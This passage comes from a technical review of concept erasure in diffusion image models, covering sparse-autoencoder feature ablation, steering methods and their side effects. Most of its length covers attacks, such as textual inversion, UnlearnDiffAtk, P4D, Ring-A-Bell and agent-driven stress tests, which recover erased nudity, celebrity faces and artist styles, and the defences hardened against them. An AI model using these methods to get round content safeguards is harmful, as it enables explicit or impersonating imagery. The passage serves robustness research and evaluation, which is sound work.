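The designated features become stronger in SAEmnesia. The top score for "flowers" rises from 0.017 to 0.040, and erasing an object takes an average multiplier of about −7, compared with about −21 when the same researchers tuned SAeUron. They also count fewer combinations of multiplier and number of features to try for each concept, seven in SAEmnesia compared with 210 in SAeUron.

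However, the penalty only encourages the designated feature to be active. It doesn't directly penalize other features for carrying the same concept, although a general penalty on total activity pushes in that direction. Results on nudity suggest that the general penalty isn't enough. A detector found 47 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts when one feature was suppressed, and nine when two were suppressed. Cassano and colleagues explain that they trained on two nudity prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", which makes two features a reasonable choice. But it also means that the developer has to know how many features a concept is split across. Similar concepts also still interfere with each other. Cats and dogs shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps in both SAeUron and the main version of SAEmnesia.

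Sharing of this kind is the target of SAEParate, which Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, introduced in May. It lets a concept use several features but trains different concepts to have different patterns of activity. For each training example, the method averages feature activities over the image, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's name, and scales the result to a vector u of length one. For two examples i and j of the same concept, it then adds the loss

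−log [ exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · u_k / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other examples in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss falls when i and j have similar patterns and when i differs from everything else. The encoder also gets an extra layer, because a single layer struggles to separate the patterns. In a smaller test on objects, a plain autoencoder erased 58.1%, adding the new loss raised this to 83.8%, and adding the extra layer as well raised it to 95.6%.

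The benefit is largest for combinations such as dogs in cartoon style, the task on which ESD destroyed most related images. SAeUron removes 63% of the target combinations, and accuracy on other objects in the same style drops to 17%. SAEParate removes 94% and keeps that accuracy at 93%. SAEParate had labels for these combinations during training, so the result shows what is possible when the developer knows in advance which distinctions will matter.

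The table gives results for erasing objects with ordinary prompts. SAeUron appears three times because the papers report different scores for it.

| Method and source of the score | Objects erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SAeUron, Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAeUron, Kim and colleagues | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
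| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| SalUn (changes weights) | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron keeps between 74% and 96% of styles, a wider gap than that between SAeUron and SAEmnesia in either of the first two rows. Different multipliers probably explain some of this spread. Cywiński and Deja's published values average about −12, and Cassano and colleagues chose much stronger ones. The supervised methods seem to erase more objects than SAeUron, but how much more they retain depends heavily on whose SAeUron score one uses, and SalUn still has the highest retention.

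Erasing several concepts at once takes little extra work with these methods, because the developer only adds features to the list. SAeUron erased six styles in a row with much less damage than the weight-based methods in the same test. Objects were again harder to erase. After nine objects, SAeUron scored 64% on erasure and 48% on retention, compared with 92% and 61% for SAEmnesia.

### Acting in the text encoder

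Other methods put the sparse autoencoder in the text encoder. They suppress features in a similar way, but they change the encoded prompt before it reaches the denoising network, so they are closer to editing the prompt than to ablating features in that network. They don't act on inputs that bypass the text encoder, such as specially chosen starting noise.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, attach an autoencoder to the tenth of the encoder's 12 layers. To erase nudity, they run a list of words for nudity through the autoencoder, which gives a set of feature activities z_C, and add a negative multiple of those features to every prompt:

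x_steered = x + W_dec · (λ · z_C)

For ordinary prompts, λ is −0.5. The formula has no threshold, so it edits even weak traces of the concept. But it shifts a prompt about a teapot by the same amount as a prompt about a nude, so a strong enough nudity signal could partly remain after the subtraction.

The harm to ordinary images seems small. Kim and Ghadiyaram showed 22 people pairs of safe images with and without the edit, and they chose the two versions almost equally often (44.7% and 44.9%). The edit adds 0.14 seconds to a three-second generation. On I2P, it cut the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%, or about 17 of 4,703 images. This reduction is less impressive than it looks because the autoencoder was trained on the I2P prompts, and a plain negative prompt reached 0.74% in the same comparison.

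*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more selective method called Interpret-then-Deactivate. For a name such as "Bill Clinton", the method collects the most active features across both words, then suppresses only those that don't also belong to a concept on a list of concepts to keep. "Nudity" and "person", for example, share features for the human body, so the method does not suppress those. This protects ordinary pictures of people, but part of the unwanted concept always remains, and a longer list leaves fewer features to suppress.

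The method also has a gate that compares the original embedding with the autoencoder's version and uses a threshold on the difference to decide whether the prompt contains a target concept. If it finds none, the original embedding continues unchanged, which avoids reconstruction error for harmless prompts. When Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once, a face classifier recognised none of them, and images of 100 other celebrities showed no measurable change. Images generated from 10,000 captions by real users, which the autoencoder had not seen in training, also barely changed.

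But the gate filters the input, which Pham and colleagues suspected many weight edits also do. If a prompt for an erased celebrity gets past the gate, nothing else stops the original model from drawing the picture. Tian and colleagues found a clear gap in reconstruction error between target concepts and others, but they measured it on unaltered names, and the autoencoder had been trained on the names of both the target and the non-target celebrities.

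### Steering without an autoencoder

Feature ablation doesn't strictly need a dictionary of features. If the developer already knows which concept to remove, comparing activations with and without it can give a direction to subtract. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, do this in FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image model built from transformer blocks, where fine-tuning is expensive. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and average the difference in activations over the pairs. Twenty pairs are enough for an object, and they use 135 for nudity. While the model runs, SHIFT subtracts a multiple of that direction:

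new X = X − α · v

FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers to attach to. In many of its blocks, text and image travel in two parallel streams that exchange information, and each block adds an update to its input. SHIFT edits the text stream after this addition, because correcting only the update would leave the part of the concept that was already in the stream. Suppose that with the concept, a value enters the block as 5 and the block adds 2, giving 7. Without the concept, the value enters as 3 and the block adds 1, giving 4. Correcting only the update changes the 2 to 1 and gives 6, while subtracting the full difference of 3 after the block gives 4. SHIFT also edits a summary of the whole prompt that FLUX feeds to every block.

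The strength α isn't fixed. It depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept's name, and inside the transformer also on a small classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the current activations. Up to a cap, the classifier's contribution is approximately

1 / (1 − p) − 1

which is 1 when p is 0.5, 4 when p is 0.8, and 0 when p is 0. This replaces SAeUron's hard threshold with a gradual one, but the weakness is similar. An input that produces the concept while looking unrelated to both checks would receive little steering. For erasing a single concept, the developer can leave out the check on the prompt.

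On the fast version of FLUX, SHIFT cut the number of exposed body parts in I2P images from 612 to 105, with almost no change in general image quality. The best fine-tuning method left more than three times as many as SHIFT. Konovalova and colleagues note that several of the methods they compared were designed for older models and have no recommended settings for FLUX, so better tuning might narrow the gap. They also state that the concept stays in the weights, and they intend SHIFT for models that a company hosts.

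### Side effects and claims of clean removal

The layers after an edit learned to work with the activations that earlier layers produce, and a value of minus eight for a "cat" feature doesn't occur when the model generates an ordinary picture. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues measured how far activations move from their normal values when edits erase objects. With a typical multiplier, 27.6% of the values in SAeUron's edited activations fell outside the range that the unedited model produces. Activation vectors that normally have a length of around 100 sometimes reached 1,000.

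Erasure also degrades the images. Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model to look for nearly blank pictures, ghostly silhouettes and blobs that clash with their surroundings. It found these artifacts in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% of images generated without erasure. SAEmnesia, which gives each concept its own feature, still had a rate of 49.8%. These rates may be too low. In a set of 150 images, the model flagged 39.5% of SAEmnesia's, whereas a majority of human annotators flagged 90.7%.

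The large negative multipliers are a more likely cause of the artifacts than a missing error term, though weaker multipliers often fail to erase the object. Cassano and colleagues tested two other autoencoder methods that subtract feature directions from the original activation, which leaves the unreconstructed part in place. These methods still produced artifacts in 43.1% and 61% of images, so a missing error term can't be the main cause.

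Their remedy, patch replacement, uses the autoencoder only as a detector. It marks each position where a concept feature exceeds its average, along with the neighbouring positions, then overwrites each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image. In an image of a horse in a field, for example, activations from the field replace those from the horse. Every activation then comes from the model itself, and there is no multiplier to tune. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 57% to 16.3%. It fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and did not improve for humans.

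Patch replacement erased objects about as often as SAeUron's multipliers did (85.4% against 87.2%). It kept more styles (86.6% against 74.1%) but fewer of the other objects (81.1% against 85.6%). When people compared its images with SAEmnesia's, they chose patch replacement in 95.5% of the cases where they had a preference. They rated both images as bad in about a fifth of all comparisons.

These findings weaken the claim that SAeUron cleanly removes an object and preserves the rest of the picture. A grey smear scores as well on unlearning accuracy as an empty field. The damage also extends to images of other objects, where patch replacement improved the standard image-quality measure from 50.6 to 34.9 (lower is better). SAeUron's results on styles may hold up better because they use a multiplier of only −1, but Cassano and colleagues didn't measure artifacts for styles.

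A low detection count is hard to interpret when ablation also damages the images, though a developer might accept a ruined image as a crude form of refusal for a dangerous concept. When Cassano and colleagues suppressed SAEmnesia's single nudity feature, the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P fell from 743 to 47, but 98% of the resulting images had artifacts. Patch replacement lowered the count to 27 and still left artifacts in 39.7% of images.

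## Attacks that recover erased artists, identities and explicit content

Most of the scores given so far come from prompts that weren't written to defeat a defence. In 2023, Pham and colleagues attacked all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by 19 September, and recovered erased concepts from each one. None of the seven ablates internal features, because methods such as SAeUron came later. But two steer the sampling process without changing the weights, so the study does compare weight changes with defences that act at inference time.

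### Searching for a lost concept

Five of the seven methods change weights: ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. The other two are negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Pham and colleagues applied them all to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the developers' erased models where they could and the developers' code otherwise. Their attacker knows the erasure method and can read the weights but not change them.

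The attacker uses textual inversion to search for a single word embedding. The search adjusts the embedding v of an invented word to minimise the average of

‖ ε − ε(z, v) ‖²

where ε is the noise added to an example picture and ε(z, v) is the network's estimate of that noise when the prompt contains the invented word. This is the model's ordinary training loss, applied to the embedding instead of the weights. The search used six example images for a style, 25 for a face and 30 for an object. Pham and colleagues then put the invented word where the concept's name would normally go and measured how often the concept appeared.

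Pham and colleagues ran two control experiments to check whether textual inversion could teach a model something it had never learned, in which case their results would prove little. First, they searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of training images, for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, but Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appeared rarely or not at all, and inversion worked much worse for those two. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Inversion produced worse zeros from the model that had never seen one.

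These controls support the method but don't fully validate it. The evidence is sample pictures without success rates, and "worse" still allows for some success. An embedding has hundreds of adjustable numbers, so part of the output can come from the attacker's example pictures. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes textual inversion as designed to represent objects that a model did not encounter in training. A recovery rate of a few percent could therefore reflect the examples more than the model. A rate of 60% across ten kinds of object that the original model could already draw is much harder to explain that way.

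Pham and colleagues also found that embeddings learned on a model with a concept erased produce that concept in the original model. They conclude that erasure mostly moves a concept to new embeddings without removing it from the network. That seems right, since an embedding that worked only because of the edited weights would probably fail in the original model.

### How much came back

For objects, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images per concept and counted those in which an image classifier recognised the concept. For identities, they erased Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and checked for them with a celebrity detector. In the table, "before" means a prompt with the concept's name and "after" means a prompt with the learned embedding.

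| Method | Objects before | Objects after | Faces before | Faces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |
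| No erasure | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |

The attack raised average recognition from 9.89% to 57.94% for objects. For faces, the paper reports a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, although its figures for the seven methods average 65.6% after the attack.

For artistic styles, 50 people compared generated images with real works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the styles matched. The average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7, higher than the rating for images from the original model. This may be because the embedding was derived from the artist's pictures, whereas the original model was prompted with only the artist's name.

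For nudity, the attack raised the average number of exposed body parts detected on the I2P prompts from 26.2 to 170.93. The original model's figure was 99.75, but it received the I2P prompts alone, most of which don't ask for nudity, while Pham and colleagues added the learned embedding to every prompt for the attacked models. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the attacked models have a greater capacity for nudity.

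Recovery rates differ widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, inversion recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images but no churches or springer spaniels. Pham and colleagues examined some of the few cases where the attack failed and found that those models could also draw badly for prompts unrelated to the erased concept. Some of the apparent robustness in the table may therefore come from general damage to the model.

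### Why guidance first looked robust

Ordinary textual inversion did not work against negative prompts, probably because guidance no longer amplifies the concept even when the network recognizes it. In the earlier example, one element of the noise estimate was 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", and guidance at a scale of 7.5 raised it to 2.45 in the undefended model. With "Van Gogh" as the negative prompt, guidance starts from 0.5 and magnifies the difference between that value and the estimate for the user's prompt. Ordinary inversion finds an embedding that behaves like the artist's name, so its estimate is also about 0.5, and the result is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.5.

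Pham and colleagues then searched instead for an embedding whose estimate, after the negative prompt has acted on it, matches what the undefended model would produce for the concept. The embedding has to overshoot the concept by enough to cancel the defence. In the example, that requires a raw estimate of 0.76, because 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.26 = 2.45.

Safe Latent Diffusion was harder to attack because its correction at each step depends on the corrections at earlier steps. Tracking all of them takes a lot of memory, so Pham and colleagues approximated the correction from a subset of steps. This defeated the weak, medium and strong settings in most cases. The maximum setting resisted attack better than anything else in the study, but it can change the content of an image entirely. Pham and colleagues also found that more memory gave a better approximation, so part of the maximum setting's resistance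 may be due to the limits of their hardware.

Once the attack took the defence into account, guidance did almost nothing to prevent the recovery of erased objects. Recognition reached 76.2% with negative prompts and 79.5% with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 77.9% for the model with no erasure. The five weight-based methods averaged 50.0%. If the researchers had tested only ordinary inversion, negative prompts would have looked more robust than any of the weight edits. Ordinary inversion had full access to the network but failed because it didn't account for the guidance.

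This comparison probably makes the weight edits look more robust than they are. Pham and colleagues designed new searches for the two guidance methods but used ordinary inversion on the other five. A search designed for a particular weight edit might recover more, and damage to the edited models may have lowered their scores too. The gap is also less consistent for faces, where attacks recovered more from Ablating Concepts than from either guidance method.

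The study confirms that a tester has to run the search with the ablation switched on, but it doesn't settle how robust feature ablation is. The method that defeated guidance should not carry over directly. Guidance subtracts a term from a finished estimate, and the attacker can compensate by making that estimate larger. SAeUron's edit grows with the feature it suppresses, so an embedding that activates a "cat" feature twice as strongly is pushed back twice as hard. The attacker would instead need an embedding that carries the concept through features SAeUron didn't select, at activations below its thresholds, or through parts of the network it doesn't edit. The 2023 results don't show how easy such an embedding is to find.

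### Attacks that use prompts

Later attacks mostly search for text, which an ordinary user could type into a service. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups three of the most common attacks by access and classes two of them, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, as white-box. Both look for a prompt that makes the defended model produce the erased concept. P4D uses an undefended copy of the model as a guide, while UnlearnDiffAtk instead relies on the defended model's own ability to classify images.

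Ring-A-Bell is a black-box attack that builds prompts from a public text encoder's representation of the concept, without using the defended model. Because the attack is transferred to that model, its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of the other two attacks.

MMA-Diffusion combines altered text with an altered image to get past filters on both the prompt and the finished picture. It is meant to work on services whose internals the attacker can't see. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, by Petsiuk and Saenko, describes concept arithmetic, an attack that requires control over sampling but no optimisation. It combines the guidance from several prompts to approximate a concept that a weight edit has blocked. Petsiuk and Saenko hypothesise that such an edit has less effect on prompts further from its target, and they tested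 hand-designed versions of the attack on nudity and 15 other concepts.

Language models can now do some of the work of finding these failures. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, agents propose hypotheses about where an erasure might fail and test them. With a lightly trained ESD model, about 70% of hypotheses exposed at least one failure. Five times as much erasure training lowered that share to 39%, but the agents still typically found one that exposed a failure within two rounds. They also found failures in every other combination of method and concept except Superman erased with MACE.

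### Erasers trained against attacks

In response, developers began building attacks into erasure. The developer searches for an input that brings the concept back, trains the model not to produce the concept from that input either, and usually repeats both steps. The main methods differ in how they search and which weights they change.

RECE, by Gong and colleagues, is the quickest, at about three seconds. It starts with a UCE edit, which replaces the matrices W_old that produce keys and values with new matrices W. It then calculates the embedding c′ that comes closest to restoring the old result for the erased concept c, by minimising

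Σ ‖ W c′ − W_old c ‖² + λ ‖ c′ ‖²

where the sum runs over the edited matrices. The second term keeps c′ short, which limits the damage to other concepts when RECE erases c′ in turn. In the earlier toy example, the edit changed W_old = (4, 1) to W = (1, 1) and lowered Van Gogh's value from 4 to 1. With a very small λ, the formula gives c′ ≈ (2, 2), whose value under the new weights is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. This embedding gets the old value back, so RECE erases it too.

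Gong and colleagues repeat this three times for nudity because the calculated embeddings no longer produced nude images after the third round. In their tests, other attacks succeeded less often against RECE than against UCE, with Ring-A-Bell's success rate falling from 33.1% to 13.4% and UnlearnDiffAtk's from 79.6% to 65.5%. Ablating Concepts, which has no attack in its training, did as well as RECE against UnlearnDiffAtk. RECE's formula finds only the embedding that best reproduces the old keys and values, but an attacker can use any input that produces a nude image.

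RECE's erasure is also limited by the word it starts from. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with "nudity", a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one exposed male body part in 60 images. On I2P, RECE reduced female nudity by 96% but male nudity by only 82%.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights fixed and inserts a small trained module after each cross-attention layer, adding 0.37% to the size of the denoising network. Training alternates between updating the modules towards ESD's target and updating a prompt to bring the concept back. A penalty discourages changes at positions in the image that don't attend to the concept's name. On ordinary objects, training without this penalty but with the learned prompt reduced the share of paraphrased requests that still produced the object from 34.9% to 20.9%. P4D recovered nudity in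 31.2% of attempts against Receler and 54.3% against ESD. Because the original network stays intact, someone with their own copy can remove the modules as easily as they could switch off feature ablation.

AdvUnlearn, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, runs a 30-step search for an adversarial embedding before every update, then applies ESD's loss to the result. The first version reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 73% to 43%, but it made ordinary images noticeably worse. Adding a loss to protect other concepts repaired most of the harm but raised the attack's success rate to 65%. Training the text encoder instead of the denoising network gave a better balance between robustness and image quality, and lowered the rate to 21%. With this version, the same attack succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches.

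Textual inversion was more successful against the same AdvUnlearn models. It recovered nudity in 39% of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 28% and various objects in 24% to 48%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger search space of embeddings. AdvUnlearn's training also searches embeddings, but for only 30 steps at a time and without example images, so it may rarely find the embeddings that textual inversion finds.

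STEREO does its search for adversarial prompts and its final fine-tuning in two separate stages.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that earlier methods steer away from the wrong point. They measured how the network's noise estimates changed when ESD erased "nudity". The estimates for "nudity" and "naked" moved a long way, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" barely moved. AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding c′ near the centre of the whole group and puts it into ESD's target in place of the name:

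target = ε*(z, ∅) − η · ( ε*(z, c′) − ε*(z, ∅) )

AEGIS also searches for an input that recovers the concept, as AdvUnlearn does, and trains the model to produce this target for that input. The change of target seems to account for much of the improvement, since making that change alone lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD from 76% to 26%. When a training step would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS cancels part of that movement to protect other concepts.

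Li and colleagues compared most of these methods on nudity. They used the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, which trains the denoising network, so that every method edited the same part of the model.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| RECE | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% |
| AdvUnlearn, denoising network | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% |
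| Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

RECE blocks most of Ring-A-Bell's ready-made prompts but does no better than ESD against the two attacks that search on the defended model, so Ring-A-Bell alone is a poor test. SalUn comes second without using any attack in training, but its images are much worse. It scores 33.6 on the standard measure of image quality, compared with 17.4 for AEGIS and 16.7 for the original model (lower is better).

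AEGIS appears to resist these attacks well, with little loss of image quality. But all three attacks search for text prompts, and Li and colleagues did not test textual inversion, which was the most effective attack against AdvUnlearn. The results also depend on the base model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, P4D recovered nudity from AEGIS in 35.9% of attempts and UnlearnDiffAtk in 26.8%, about three times the rates on version 1.4.

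### What hardening costs

Scores for the same method vary so much between papers that small differences mean little. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO's erasure of nudity 4.2% of the time in *BARRIER* (2026), 14.1% in the AEGIS paper and 31.0% in tests by Yin et al. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against Receler on nudity 1.1% of the time in Receler's own paper, while Li and colleagues found 20.4%. Differences in prompts, detector settings and how hard the attacker searches could produce gaps this large.

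*BARRIER* also finds that AdvUnlearn is weak against textual inversion, which recovers nudity in 66.3% of attempts, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds in only 3.4%. Against STEREO, each attack succeeds in 4.2% of attempts. *BARRIER* notes that low scores are to be expected from methods "optimized directly against these attacks", so STEREO might not do as well against an attack it wasn't trained on. BARRIER's own erasure method, which uses no attacks in training, is more vulnerable to UnlearnDiffAtk (37.9%) than to inversion (13.7%).

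Lu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of robustness with retention. They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, then tried to recover each one with textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk. The first three columns of numbers show how often a classifier found the erased concept, and the last shows the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts kept |
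|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

These methods score similarly on ordinary prompts, from 0% to 4.4%, but their scores range from 0.6% to 71.2% under textual inversion. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?* that inversion is so effective because it combines access to the weights, example images and the freedom to use embeddings that match no word.

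The three methods that inversion defeats most often, UCE, ESD-x and RECE, change only the cross-attention layers. Inversion succeeds about half as often against ESD-u, which changes the other layers, as against ESD-x, and ESD-u's retention is less than one percentage point lower. So which weights a method changes can matter as much as training against attacks. RECE's extra rounds help a great deal against UnlearnDiffAtk, but they reduce inversion's success rate by only 13 points compared with UCE.

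ESD-u's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Pham and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase objects, nine of which are also in this test, and recovered 60.1%. Lu and colleagues' figure includes three styles, which might explain part of the difference but probably not all.

The methods that resist inversion best all lose a lot of other content. Gradient ascent blocks inversion almost completely, but the classifier recognises only 52.2% of unrelated concepts, compared with 75.0% for UCE. STEREO loses nearly as much. The task vector resists inversion as well as STEREO does and scores 7.6 points higher on unrelated concepts, although UnlearnDiffAtk defeats it more often than it defeats STEREO. In the task-vector paper, Pham and colleagues likewise found that inversion brought back objects erased by four other methods but not by theirs. Neither the task vector nor gradient ascent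 involves training against adversarial prompts, so a developer can make a model resist inversion without it.

Newer comparisons also find that robust erasure can damage other concepts. Chatthee and colleagues report that STEREO and DUO, another method built for robustness, resist inversion more strongly than the alternatives but significantly harm concepts they should preserve. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) finds that after several methods erase garbage trucks, the model can no longer draw a tow truck. Its own training-free method, PARSE, searches for the inputs that trigger a concept, and it achieves the best robustness across nudity, styles and objects with almost no loss of general image quality. If that result holds up under attacks designed for PARSE, robust erasure does not have to cause the losses seen with STEREO and gradient ascent.

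## The same attacks on feature ablation, side by side with fine-tuning

Researchers have also run these attacks against feature ablation, and the first comparison strongly favoured it. In January 2025, Cywiński and Deja used UnlearnDiffAtk to attack SAeUron, which filters internal activations, and several models with edited weights. Unlearning accuracy fell sharply for the edited models but barely changed for SAeUron. They concluded that the other methods mostly mask a concept, whereas SAeUron's filtering keeps it blocked.

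Results were much less favourable in a later test, in which Cassano and colleagues attacked SAeUron and their own method, SAEmnesia, with the same settings. SAeUron's unlearning accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 34.2%, and SAEmnesia's from 97.6% to 57.5%. If the classifier is right, the erased concept came back in about two thirds of attempts against SAeUron.

### Styles and objects

The two tests almost certainly used different concepts. Cassano and colleagues attacked the objects in UnlearnCanvas. Cywiński and Deja present their main result as a chart without printed values and don't say which concepts it covers, but they discuss objects and nudity in separate appendices, so the main result most likely covers styles. In the appendix on objects, they report that "unlearning accuracy drops significantly under attack", which agrees with what Cassano and colleagues found. The claim of a minimal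 drop therefore applies to styles, where SAeUron already did best on ordinary prompts.

Styles may be harder to recover because almost all of an image's style passes through the block where SAeUron edits it, whereas other parts of the network also help to draw objects. A prompt could therefore restore an object through layers that SAeUron doesn't edit.

Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the drop, because all 20 multipliers that Cassano and colleagues list for SAeUron match a list in one version of Cywiński and Deja's own paper. These average −21, while those in another version are weaker, averaging −12. SAEmnesia kept more of its accuracy with multipliers averaging about −7, so a strong multiplier doesn't make a method robust by itself.

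SAeUron's threshold helps explain why. In the earlier toy example, a "cat" feature had an activity of 4.0 and a threshold of 0.6, and the edit turned the 4.0 into −8. If a different prompt lowers the activity to just above 0.6, the edited value is about −1 × 2.0 × 0.6 = −1.2. Just below 0.6, the edit switches off and the activity passes through unchanged. A prompt can therefore get at most about 0.6 through this feature at one position, 15% of the original 4.0. A multiplier of −20 would change the value just above the threshold to about −24, but activity below the threshold would still pass. Any more "cat" has to come through features that SAeUron didn't select, which the multiplier doesn't affect either.

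The threshold also makes the attack results harder to interpret. UnlearnDiffAtk uses gradients to choose its words, and neither paper says whether the gradients passed through the autoencoder and the edit. Even if they did, a gradient can't capture the jump at 0.6. It steers the search toward lower feature activity above the threshold and higher activity below it. Missing or misleading gradients would weaken the attack, so they could make SAeUron look more robust on styles than it is, but they can't explain the large drop on objects.

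The attack's objective may also be poorly suited to testing ablation. UnlearnDiffAtk scores a prompt by how well the defended network, given that prompt, predicts the noise in a noisy picture of the erased concept. But SAeUron's features respond to the picture as well as the prompt. Cywiński and Deja could identify the object from features recorded while the network ran with an empty prompt. During the attack, the picture probably activates the concept's features, and the edit then distorts the noise estimate regardless of the prompt. The scores would therefore give the search little information about which prompts are better.

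This property is also the best argument for ablation inside the denoising network. Many weight edits are tied to a name or a list of prompts, so an unusual prompt can get around them. An edit that reacts to the emerging picture can remove a concept however the prompt evoked it, if the picture activates the selected features. An attack suited to this defence would need a different objective, such as one that scores the finished picture, and neither paper used one.

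### Recovered objects or lucky guesses

Cywiński and Deja argue that the drop on objects is largely due to how the attack is scored. After each of up to 40 steps, the attack runs a classifier on the picture and counts a success if the most likely object is the erased one. The classifier always outputs one of its object labels, even if the picture contains none of those objects. In the four examples they show (architecture, flames, trees and statues), they report that the object is still absent after a "successful" attack.

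The arithmetic makes this plausible. A classifier guessing evenly among 20 objects would name the erased one 5% of the time. Over 40 independent guesses, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Successive images in a search resemble each other, so a search gives fewer than 40 independent guesses. But about 17 independent guesses per image would be enough to lower SAeUron's accuracy from 83.7% to 34.2%, and about ten would account for SAEmnesia's drop. The UnlearnCanvas classifier also tends to label ESD's shapeless textures "Sea" or "Trees", so lucky guesses would be more common for some objects than for others.

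To support this, Cywiński and Deja used CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text, to compare each image with the name of the erased object. The average rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403 after successful attacks, which suggests that many of the successes aren't real. We can't tell how many, because they give no score for pictures in which the object is plainly visible. Ordinary Stable Diffusion images score only about 0.31 against their full captions, so the whole range is narrow. A minority of attacks could also have recovered the object completely without raising the average much.

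As a control, the tester could count how often the classifier names some other absent object during the same 40 checks, which would measure the rate of lucky guesses. Without this control, 66% is best read as an upper limit on how often this search recovered an object from SAeUron, though a stronger search might recover more.

The scoring problem would also inflate attack success against fine-tuned models that replace an erased object with something unrecognisable. Cassano and colleagues did not include fine-tuned models in their attack test, so their figures don't show whether ablation keeps objects erased better or worse than fine-tuning does.

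### Finding the object and removing it

In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues repeated the attack against patch replacement, which uses the autoencoder's features only to locate an object and then overwrites the activations there. The table gives unlearning accuracy on objects, so higher is better.

| Features and type of edit | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, multipliers | 83.7% | 34.2% |
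| SAeUron, patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% |
| SAEmnesia, multipliers | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia, patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% |

Cassano and colleagues judge robustness by how far accuracy drops under attack. Patch replacement with SAEmnesia's features does best by that measure, losing 34.9 points compared with 40.1 for the multipliers, but a method that erases less to begin with also has less accuracy to lose. After the attack, patch replacement has slightly lower accuracy in both pairs, although the difference of 1.3 points for SAEmnesia is too small to matter, because SAEmnesia's accuracy on ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points across random seeds.

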